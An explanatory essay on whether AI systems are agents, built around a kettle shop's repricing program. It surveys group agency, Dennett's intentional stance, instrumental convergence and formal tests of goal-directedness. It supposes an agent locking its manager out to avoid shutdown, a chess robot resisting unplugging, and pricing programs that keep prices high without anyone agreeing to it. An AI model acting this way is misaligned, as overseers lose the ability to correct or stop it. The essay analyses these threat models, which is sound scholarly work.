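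They then imagine that Volkswagen has replaced its engineers with an advanced AI system. Management tells it to make the car pass the test without raising costs, and it invents the same trick. They think this designer has no intentions, so they look one step further back, to the managers who commissioned the AI system and the human software engineers who built it. They ask whether any of these people considered that it might find an illegal solution. If machines had built the AI system too, one could keep going back until one reached people.

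This procedure will always find somebody, since every computer system has people somewhere in its history. It is therefore useful for listing people to question, but less useful for showing that any of them made the decision. Somebody at Volkswagen wrote code to beat a test. At the kettle shop, by contrast, the manager chose profit from a menu and an engineer wrote a learning rule, but quite possibly nobody decided to charge €90.

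### The company as the one who acts

If no single person made the decision, perhaps the company did. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a claim can be literally true. They describe an agent as something that has a picture of how things are, has aims for how they should be, and can act on the two together. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures for gathering information and making decisions. It is then a *group agent*, with views that may differ from those of most of its members.

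Suppose the shop has three directors, who agree to raise the price of kettles during the boil-water notice only if the shop's costs have gone up and customers can still buy kettles elsewhere in town.

| | Have costs gone up? | Can customers buy elsewhere? | Raise the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

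Although each director is consistent, the majority contradicts itself by accepting both reasons for raising the price and rejecting the conclusion. A company that has to explain itself to customers and banks can't follow the majority on every question. It might vote only on the reasons and accept the conclusion that follows, in which case it raises the price even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

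A pricing program can be part of a procedure like this, so List and Pettit's theory helps explain how €32.50 could be the company's decision without being any particular person's. But a group agent must also be able to notice and address conflicts between its judgements. If nobody at the shop ever looks at what the program does, the case for calling its prices the company's considered decisions is much weaker.

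The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis applies the extended mind thesis to companies in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, so that algorithms can be part of how a company thinks. He explains the need for this in Oxford Law Blogs (2019). The law usually works out what a company knew or intended from the mental states of its employees. Since an algorithm is not an employee and, in law, has no mental states, a company that replaced its staff with software could end up with no relevant knowledge or intentions.

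His remedy is a parity principle for companies. If a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, we should attribute to the company the mental states it would have if employees had behaved the same way. For example, if clerks selling scarce kettles for €90 would show that the shop meant to profit from the shortage, then a program selling them at that price shows it too. The knowledge and intention belong to the company, so Diamantis deliberately avoids any appeal to robot minds.

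This requires a way to tell which algorithms are the company's own. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a company *employs* an algorithm if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. The shop certainly benefits from the repricing program. Its control is more doubtful, because the manager can change the settings and switch the program off, but only the vendor can change how the program learns.

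It also matters how well the company can use what its software contains. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a score for how well a company can establish a given fact. It rewards speed and reliability:

score = 1 / (1 + t/τ) × (1 − e)

Here *t* is the expected time to find out, τ (tau) is a reference time that depends on the context, and *e* is the total error rate. If errors in finding, generating and checking an answer are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is the product of the chances of avoiding each.

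Suppose the fact is that the shop sells an item for more than three times its cost, and the reference time is ten minutes. The shop's language-model assistant makes errors 5% of the time when finding records, 10% when writing an answer and 2% when checking it, so its chance of being right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%.

| Way of finding out | Time | Total error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee reads through the records | 90 minutes | 0% | 0.10 |
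| A database search | 1 minute | 1% | 0.90 |
| A language-model assistant | 30 seconds | 16% | 0.80 |

The company gets the score of its best method, 0.90. If the threshold for knowledge is 0.85, the company knows about the €90 kettle. With only the assistant, which is faster but scores below 0.85, it would not know. Unlike Otto's notebook, which reliably returns what he wrote in it, a language model can return a plausible falsehood, and the scoring reflects this difference.

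But the company would get the same score if nobody had ever run the search. Perrier intends this, because the paper treats corporate knowledge as a capability, but that is much broader than the usual meaning of "know". Otto, by contrast, had written the address down. The score seems to be a better measure of what a company could easily have found out, which may be what customers want to know.

### Language models as social technologies

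If the manager replaces the repricing tool with a language-model agent, the list of contributors becomes enormous. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that we should not think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price, for example, summarises information about costs and wants that no buyer needs to know in detail. A large model similarly produces an imperfect summary of human writing, which users can rearrange in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing indirectly on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

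Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four, develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They describe a language model as creating a social relation between its users and the people who wrote its training texts. Users don't notice this relation because they seem to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi also warn that statistical models trained to do well on average tend to do worse in rare or new situations, possibly without any sign of it. A town's first boil-water notice in thirty years is one such situation.

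The comparison helps explain where a model's abilities come from, but it is less convincing as an argument that models aren't agents. Farrell and colleagues contrast these systems with people and animals, which perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their mental models of it and devise new goals. That contrast fits a model that answers one prompt and stops. A model running in a loop with tools can take in the results of its actions and revise its plan, so any remaining difference lies more in where its goals come from.

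A social technology may also be an agent. Farrell and colleagues think it is natural but mistaken to see markets and bureaucracies as agents. They may be right about markets, which have no procedure for settling on a common aim. But a well-run bureaucracy is a good candidate for a group agent on List and Pettit's account. If it is one, then something that organises other people's knowledge may also have goals.

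### Where the extension reading breaks down

An extension should presumably do something its principal could have foreseen. Diamantis points out that the most powerful algorithms teach themselves to make decisions and can cause harm even when everyone involved is innocent. Johnson would reply that people who launch such a program have still acted, though riskily. Both can be right, because how much the manager foresaw depends on how we describe the outcome. Hardly anyone would have predicted a €90 kettle on that particular morning, but it was quite predictable that prices would jump if every rival sold out, and a cautious manager would have set a maximum price.

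A user can foresee what a system will do without understanding why. Otto can read his notebook, but a manager who uses a large neural network may correctly expect it to raise prices on Fridays and have no idea why it does so. The network then extends the manager's abilities much further than the manager's understanding, which makes mistakes hard to spot.

It is also harder to see the system as an extension of the principal when the principal would reject the result. If the manager would not have let the €90 price stand after seeing it and the reason for it, it is odd to call that price an expression of the manager's will, though the manager may still have to answer for it. But this test is easy to abuse. At eleven o'clock, the same program raised the price to €32.50 in response to an empty shelf, and the manager kept the money. Someone who accepts a program's gains as their own work can't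 disown it only when customers complain.

A harder problem arises when a system serves several principals. Suppose the vendor takes 1% of the shop's revenue as its fee. At €27.50 the shop would sell ten kettles, for revenue of €275 and a profit of €75. At €32.50 it would sell eight, for revenue of €260 and a profit of €100. The higher price is better for the shop, but the lower one earns the vendor a larger fee. If the vendor has quietly designed the program to favour revenue, the manager is using a tool that partly serves someone else. Otto would be in a similar position if his notebook came from a publisher who had altered the addresses to send him past its bookshops.

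Suppose that three competing shops rent the same program, and it learns to keep all their prices high, yet nobody at any of the shops made a deal with a competitor. Diamantis counts matching, inflated prices set by retailers' algorithms among the harms that deserve investigation. If we call the program a joint extension of the three managers, we credit them with an agreement they never made, but if we call it three separate extensions, we leave out the coordination that kept prices high.

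## The system as an agent with goals of its own

The high prices at the three shops are easier to explain if we ignore the managers. Each copy of the program seeks its own shop's profit, and each has found that when it undercuts the other two, they lower their prices too and all three earn less. Prices can therefore stay high without anyone having agreed to it. This explanation treats the program as an agent, and Dennett gives the best-known account of what that involves.

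### Predicting a price from beliefs and desires

Dennett distinguished three *stances* for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. In principle, someone could predict the price of a kettle by tracing every current through the vendor's server. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing works as its designers intended. An engineer who knows the 50-cent rule can predict the price without considering the electronics. From the *intentional stance*, one can ignore the design too. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

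Suppose the owner of a rival shop has three kettles left. She charges €30, as does the next cheapest rival, and our shop charges €29.50. She wonders what the program will do if she cuts her price to €26, and reasons as follows:

1. *Beliefs.* The program reads prices and stock every hour, so it will know that she charges €26 and has only three kettles. From past sales it will expect ten people to buy a kettle in the next hour, each from the cheapest shop that still has one.
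2. *Desires.* The shop bought the program to make money, so it wants profit.
3. *Choice.* At €25.50 it would sell all ten kettles and earn 10 × €5.50 = €55.00. At €29.50 it would lose three sales to her but earn 7 × €9.50 = €66.50.

She therefore predicts, without seeing any code, that the price will stay at €29.50. But if the shop uses the fixed 50-cent rule, the price will drop to €25.50.

If it does drop, she can revise her account. She may have been wrong about the program's beliefs, if it can tell that she has kettles but not how many, or about its desires, if it wants market share. She could also stop attributing beliefs and desires to it and guess the rule it follows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models. We know roughly what animals want (mostly feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so we can infer what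 they believe from what they do. We are unsure what a language model wants or believes, and several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to limit how freely we can choose among them.

### From a useful description to a true one

For Dennett, anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. This seems to make agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List keeps Dennett's method but argues that the success of an intentional explanation is evidence that a system is an agent, not what makes it one. We believe in gravity on similar grounds, because assuming that it exists explains so much.

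List proposes that a system has free will, in a practical sense, if we have good explanatory reasons to think that it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

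He doesn't require consciousness, and he thinks that moral responsibility takes more than these three.

List argues that choice depends on what is possible at the level where we talk about beliefs and goals, which leaves out finer details. At that level, a computer can have alternative possibilities even though its full state at one moment fixes what it does next. Consider the self-learning program that tries its less promising price about one hour in a hundred. Given the rivals' prices and the program's two estimates, it could post either €29.50 or €29.90. Only one price is possible if we add the exact state of its random-number generator, but that is one of the details left out.

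To check for causal control, we ask whether the system would have acted differently without the goal, and whether, with the goal, it would have acted the same way in slightly different circumstances. If the manager had picked "sell as much stock as possible" from the menu, the program would not have charged €90 for the kettle. With profit as its goal, it would have charged €90 even if the server had stored the sales data at a different memory address. The price therefore depended on the goal rather than on the exact state of the memory.

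These tests are easy to pass, so List also requires the agent description to be clearly better than the alternatives. We can describe a chess computer as considering its possible moves and choosing the one it rates highest, but we can also describe it as a function that gives a move for every position. Since the second description explains the play about as well and is arguably simpler, he doesn't credit the chess computer with free will, nor a thermostat. The fixed 50-cent rule doesn't meet this requirement, and the self-learning program probably doesn't either, because the engineer can explain everything it does with two estimates and a short instruction.

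List suggests that a system may count as an agent if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations become practically infeasible. Complexity alone does not seem to be enough. Nobody can forecast the weather molecule by molecule, but meteorologists can use fronts and air pressure without attributing goals to storms. The case for agency is better when attributing goals to a system lets us predict things that we could not predict from any other manageable description. Suppose the website rejects the price changes of the language-model agent that has to clear the kettles by March. We might expect the agent to try a discount code, and then a bundle. "It is trying to clear the kettles" covers all of these attempts, and it is hard to think of another short description that would.

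Philosophers disagree about whether such a system has beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many of the main theories allow it. Language agents easily qualify as having beliefs under theories that define belief by how a system is disposed to behave and reason, but they may not under one that requires an internal make-up like a human's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), however, finds no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality. Grindrod argues that language models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world, which on one theory of language would be enough for the words to be about something. The paper replies that a model's words could be about kettles, for example, without the model intending anything.

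These two conclusions are compatible, since one concerns what theories permit and the other what anyone has established. List regards the question as largely empirical and cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that track where places are and when things happened. This is some evidence that the models represent the world internally, which is roughly the function of beliefs, but much weaker evidence that they have desires.

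### Means that serve many ends

We may be able to predict some of what a goal-directed system will do without knowing its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play when it's unplugged. It will resist changes to its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. It will also try to acquire energy, matter and computing time, because they help with almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

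Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can't rely on a very intelligent system to have goals we like.

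Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, an agent has an instrumental reason to survive if surviving makes it more likely to achieve its goal, even if it doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources after it has done what it was asked. Bostrom imagines one that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for and then counts them again and again, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded and it has no other use for the resources.

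Suppose the agent that has to clear the kettles assigns a utility of 1 to clearing them by March and 0 to failing. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and a 40% chance if the manager switches it off, which the manager is 20% likely to do. It could lock the manager out of the settings page.

Leave the settings page alone: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80  
Lock the manager out: 0.90

So locking the manager out has the higher expected utility, even though nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

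Besides having a goal, a system must meet several conditions to reach this result. The goal has to extend far enough into the future. The repricing program maximises profit over the next hour, and switching it off next week wouldn't change that profit. The system also has to represent how being switched off would affect its goal, and it needs an action that would prevent the shutdown. The repricing program forecasts only sales and can only post prices. Finally, the system has to choose roughly as an expected-utility maximiser does, and it mustn't value anything else enough to outweigh the gain. If locking the manager out lowers our agent's utility by 0.2, the expected utility of that option falls to 0.70 and the agent leaves the settings page alone.

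In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concentrates on this last condition. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger than the claim that power would be useful to many of them, or even that they will pursue it. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't establish this stronger claim. He also doubts that training will produce systems with such single-minded goals, partly because language models understand human morality fairly well. When he told GPT-4o to suppose its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer in a conversation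 is weak evidence of how it would act with tools and a deadline.

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. In a model by Turner and colleagues, being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many states, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states forever but can't leave the network. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being off concedes that counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

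In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a more general proof. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose the agent can move to a wider position, where it can choose between outcomes A and B, or to a narrower one, where it can only get A. Half of such agents prefer B and take the wider position. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way, so they pick at random. Three quarters therefore end up in the wider position. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, almost all of them take it.

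Tarsney argues that survival usually widens an agent's options, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. He acknowledges that this is an idealisation, and it doesn't quite hold in the shop. If the manager switches the agent off, the manager will take over the pricing, but if the agent stays on and does nothing, the manager may assume that all is well. Each position leaves open some possibilities that the other doesn't, so we can't use the proof to predict which one the agent would choose. Tarsney accepts that many real choices are like this and that we can't predict them without knowing something about the agent's goals. He expects the proof to be more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

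So the prediction depends on the kind of system. The argument gives the manager a reason to worry about a system that plans months ahead and can change its own access rights, but hardly any reason to worry about one that sets the next hour's price.

### Degrees and profiles

Most of these conditions come in degrees, which is one reason to treat agency as a matter of degree too. Chan and colleagues list four features of agency: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They illustrate the differences in degree with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. Many factory robots operate without supervision, but Chan and colleagues deny them agency because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they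 are making.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems on four scales from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how far a system can act without outside direction. *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so physical surroundings count for more than simulated ones. *Goal complexity* rises the more a system has to break a goal into subgoals and balance them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do. The paper rates a Waymo driverless car and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equipped with tools such as browser control. The last row of the table applies the paper's definitions to the self-learning repricing program.

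| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Repricing program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The car scores higher on efficacy because nobody can undo a collision, and the language model scores higher on generality because the car can only drive. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much stronger models. A current model that works for hours without help probably deserves a 4 for autonomy, and a higher efficacy score if its user lets it spend money or run machinery. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such changes, since new tools or a longer memory can alter a system's ratings even when the model stays the same.

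Judged by Chan and colleagues' features, both systems also score high for underspecification, because a passenger gives the car only a destination and a user gives Claude a task in ordinary language. The car always acts directly on the world, but Claude does so only if the user doesn't have to approve each step. Claude can also work towards goals that take longer than a taxi ride.

The repricing program scores only 1 for autonomy, which is surprising because no one checks its prices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives a 1 to a system that automates a single task while people directly oversee the others, however freely it performs that task. Chan and colleagues would rate the same program high for directness of impact. Adding up the scores and calling the total "agency" would therefore be a mistake.

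Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gives more weight to the differences between scores. He rates a video recommendation system, trained to maximise viewing time, on eight dimensions. It scores high on goal-directedness and structural coherence (how well its parts work together), and fairly well on learning and flexibility. Its autonomy is low to moderate because it acts only when a user does something. Its temporal coherence is also low to moderate because it can plan a sequence of videos but has no lasting memory. It scores very low on embodiment and on reflexivity, the ability to reflect on its own goals.

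According to Crook, no familiar thing has this kind of profile, whether a bacterium, a human being or an industrial robot. This matters because people recognise agents largely by their bodies and independent movement. The recommender has neither, but it learns and pursues goals effectively, which is part of what makes an agent hard to deal with. Someone who means to be in bed by eleven may still be watching videos at one without noticing that something was working against the plan, and a customer looking at the price of a kettle has even fewer signs that an agent is involved.

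### Does an agent have to be alive?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies that any algorithm is an agent, however well it performs. His model of an agent is a living cell, which makes its own enzymes and membranes. These in turn sustain the processes that make them. Jaeger holds that this self-manufacture, or *autopoiesis*, gives even a bacterium a goal nobody assigned it, which is to stay alive. A program gets its instructions, objective, data and computing environment from people, so in his view it always acts on someone else's behalf, and "AI agent" is a misnomer.

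Jaeger doesn't think larger models will change this, because organisms are organised differently from programs. In a cell, genes help build the machinery that reads them, while engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware. Organisms also live in a world where it is often unclear what the problem is, whereas a program deals only with data that somebody has put into a suitable form. The repricing program, for instance, had no data on the boil-water notice, only on the empty shelves that followed.

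List's point that a program can be an algorithm at one level and have goals at another answers part of this. Jaeger could object that a language model has no real higher level, because the patterns it finds were already in its training data, even if people couldn't see them. But List's test for causal control doesn't depend on where a pattern came from. If changing the goal would have changed the price, the goal helps to explain the price, even if everything about it was in the code from the start.

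The reply doesn't answer the argument about self-manufacture, which doesn't rest on a low-level description. The repricing program doesn't repair its server or obtain its own electricity, and it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for it. If an agent has to act for its own sake in this sense, then Jaeger is right that the program isn't one, and neither is the Waymo car. List uses a less demanding definition of "agent", though a biologist may have good reasons to prefer Jaeger's.

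This matters less to the manager than it may seem, however, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on machines having an intrinsic drive to preserve themselves, which Jaeger says they lack. The agent locked the manager out as a means to its goal of selling kettles.

Jaeger's claim that a program's goals come from outside is also less important to his case than it seems. Suppose a laboratory builds a bacterium to digest spilled oil. Its purpose comes from outside, but Jaeger would presumably still count it as an agent because it makes and maintains itself.

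A goal can also be a system's own in the sense that the system acts to keep it, which doesn't require life. If the manager changes the menu setting from profit to selling as much stock as possible, the repricing program will pursue the new goal from the next hour on and do nothing to keep the old one. A system of the kind Bostrom describes would have a reason to prevent the change, because the old goal would be less likely to be achieved after it. The manager could then no longer easily change the goal, despite having supplied it.

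## Inferring from behaviour whether a system is an agent

A shop manager who uses a pricing program can change its goal and watch what happens, but the owner of a rival shop has only a record of the prices it sets. She can still ask whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains that record. Researchers have developed formal tests of this question, most of which start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

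### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. A *device description* maps inputs directly to outputs, without reference to goals. An *agent description* gives the system a goal and predicts that it will usually do whatever serves that goal best. The observer takes a weighted average, called a *mixture*, of the predictions of many device descriptions, and another of the predictions of many agent descriptions, so she doesn't have to pick one rule or goal in advance. Each description is weighted by how plausible it seemed at the start.

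Let M_d be the probability that the device mixture gives to the behaviour she observed, and M_g the probability that the agent mixture gives to it. If she considers agents and devices equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule (the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence) gives:

P(agent given behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Real agents make mistakes, so each agent description includes an error rate, the probability that the system takes an action other than one of the best. Nobody knows this rate, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. For a single goal, the behaviour then has this probability:

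(product over all steps of 1/k) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T⁺)

*T* is the number of steps, T⁺ is the number at which the system took a best action, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of *T*. At each step, *k* is the number of best actions if the system took one of them, and the number of other actions if it didn't. M_g is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the goals.

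For devices, the observer sorts the steps by context, meaning the circumstances the device can react to. In each context every action has a fixed but unknown probability, and she starts by treating all combinations of these probabilities as equally likely. If there are *A* possible actions, and the system took them n₁, n₂, … times during the *n* steps in a context, then:

M_d = product over all contexts of (A − 1)! × (n₁! × n₂! × … ) / (n + A − 1)!

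Suppose a program can price a kettle 10 cents, 50 cents, €1 or €2 below the cheapest rival, and for ten hours it always chooses 50 cents. The rival's owner thinks of four goals the program might have. Currently, the 10-cent gap brings in the highest margin per kettle, the 50-cent gap the most profit, the €1 gap the most revenue, and the €2 gap the most sales.

The profit goal fits all ten steps, with one best action each time, so its probability is 1 × 1/11 × 1 = 1/11. The other three goals fit none of the steps. Each has a probability of about 1 in 650,000, which we can ignore. If the device description has only one context, the two mixtures are:

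M_g = 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44 ≈ 0.0227  
M_d = 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286 ≈ 0.0035

The probability that the program is an agent is therefore 0.0227 / 0.0262, or about 0.87.

Now suppose the owner is more imaginative and thinks of 100 goals, of which only profit fits. M_g falls to 1/1,100 and the probability of an agent to about 0.21. The prices are exactly the same as before, and all that has changed is that she has thought of 96 more things the program might have wanted. (With 26 goals the two descriptions would be equally likely.)

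More evidence can make up for a low starting weight. If the program keeps using the same gap for T hours, the odds of agent to device are (T + 2)(T + 3) divided by six times the number of goals. With 100 goals, the odds are even after 22 hours, and the probability of an agent is about 95% after 100 hours. This isn't very reassuring, because a machine with a stuck button would also get a high probability of being an agent if somebody had listed a goal that the button served. The agent description is favoured because it requires estimating only one error rate, while the device description requires estimating separately how rare each of the other three gaps is.

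The result also depends on what the device can react to. Suppose the program instead used the 50-cent gap for five hours and the 10-cent gap for the five hours when a rival had sold out, and that each choice was the most profitable at the time.

| Behaviour over ten hours | What the device can react to | Probability of an agent, 4 goals | Probability of an agent, 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap throughout | Nothing | 0.87 | 0.21 |
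| Two gaps, five hours each | Nothing | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Two gaps, five hours each | Whether a rival has sold out | 0.99 | 0.74 |

As with Floridi and Sanders's three tests, an observer who ignores stock levels is more likely to see an agent.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving simpler descriptions more weight, with a description *n* bits long getting a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Far-fetched goals would then hardly reduce the weight of plausible ones. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A subtler problem is that anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best action, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of that program. One remedy they discuss is to penalise descriptions for computation time as well as length. They say that the probability still reflects the observer's biases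 and background knowledge.

They tried the test in a simple grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a particular balloon. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. The numbers in the table are negative natural logarithms of the probability each mixture gave the path, so a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 7 means that one mixture gave the path about 1,000 times the probability that the other did.

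| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

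The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only if the agent descriptions allow for an occasional change of goal. Without that allowance, its agent score is 92.1, which is worse than its device score. The triangle that turned at walls might have scored better as an agent if the list of goals had included "avoid walls". The test can only answer "agent" or "device", even for the triangle that moved at random. Guessing each of that triangle's moves with a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture, yet the test gives a 92% probability that it is a device.

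### How strongly a goal shows in behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a policy π and a utility function U:

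MEG = max over p of E_π [ sum over decisions of ( ln p(choice) − ln(1/number of options) ) ]

Here *p* is a model of how something that pursues U would behave, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For every level of success at U, the calculation includes the model that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible (*entropy* is a measure of randomness). Each model therefore assumes only a goal and a level of competence, and the score comes from the model that best predicts the system's behaviour.

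MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts an 80% chance of this, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a model that predicts a 50% chance for each side, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69 because it is just as systematic, though one could put a minus sign in front of its score.

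A pricing program that chose the most profitable of four gaps ten times in a row would score 10 × ln 4, or 13.9. MEG measures the evidence that a system's choices were no accident, and the program would have had more opportunities than the mouse to provide it. The higher score doesn't mean that the program wants profit twenty times as much as the mouse wants cheese.

If a system's goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind. When they made the target area larger, the score for reaching it fell, even for a program that played perfectly, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. But the best score over all goals stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach only those. A search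 for the best-fitting goal can therefore find a narrower goal than the one the program was given.

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour can also identify a means instead of an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will look at least as strongly directed at the earlier outcome as at the later one. For instance, if today's prices affect this year's profit only through this week's sales, a program that seeks profit over the year will look at least as strongly directed at some pattern of sales this week as at the profit.

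The rival's owner couldn't calculate MEG from her log alone. She would also need to test other policies in the same market, or in a good simulation of it, to find out what each would have achieved.

### Do language models try their hardest?

A system may pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still fail because it isn't very capable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability:

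goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose a language-model agent has to price kettles to earn as much as it can in a day. Random prices would earn €200, and separate tests of the agent's forecasting and arithmetic suggest that it could earn €600. If it earns €500, it has made €300 of the possible €400 gain over random pricing, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weaker model that earns €400 scores 1 if that is the most it could earn.

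Everitt and colleagues used tasks with three to five blocks of different heights. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every reading contained a random error. In a separate test, they checked how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated which blocks a model with errors of that size would pick, and compared the simulated towers with the ones the model built. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment garbled some of the model's actions and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

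Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. The length of the conversation wasn't the main reason. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves.

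The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores are also hard to interpret, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how well a model pursued the goal in its instructions, and developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the stated goal half-heartedly, or it may be pursuing both that goal and brevity quite efficiently.

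Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a clearer case of a competing influence. They had OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. It made the best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. They suspect the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth collecting.

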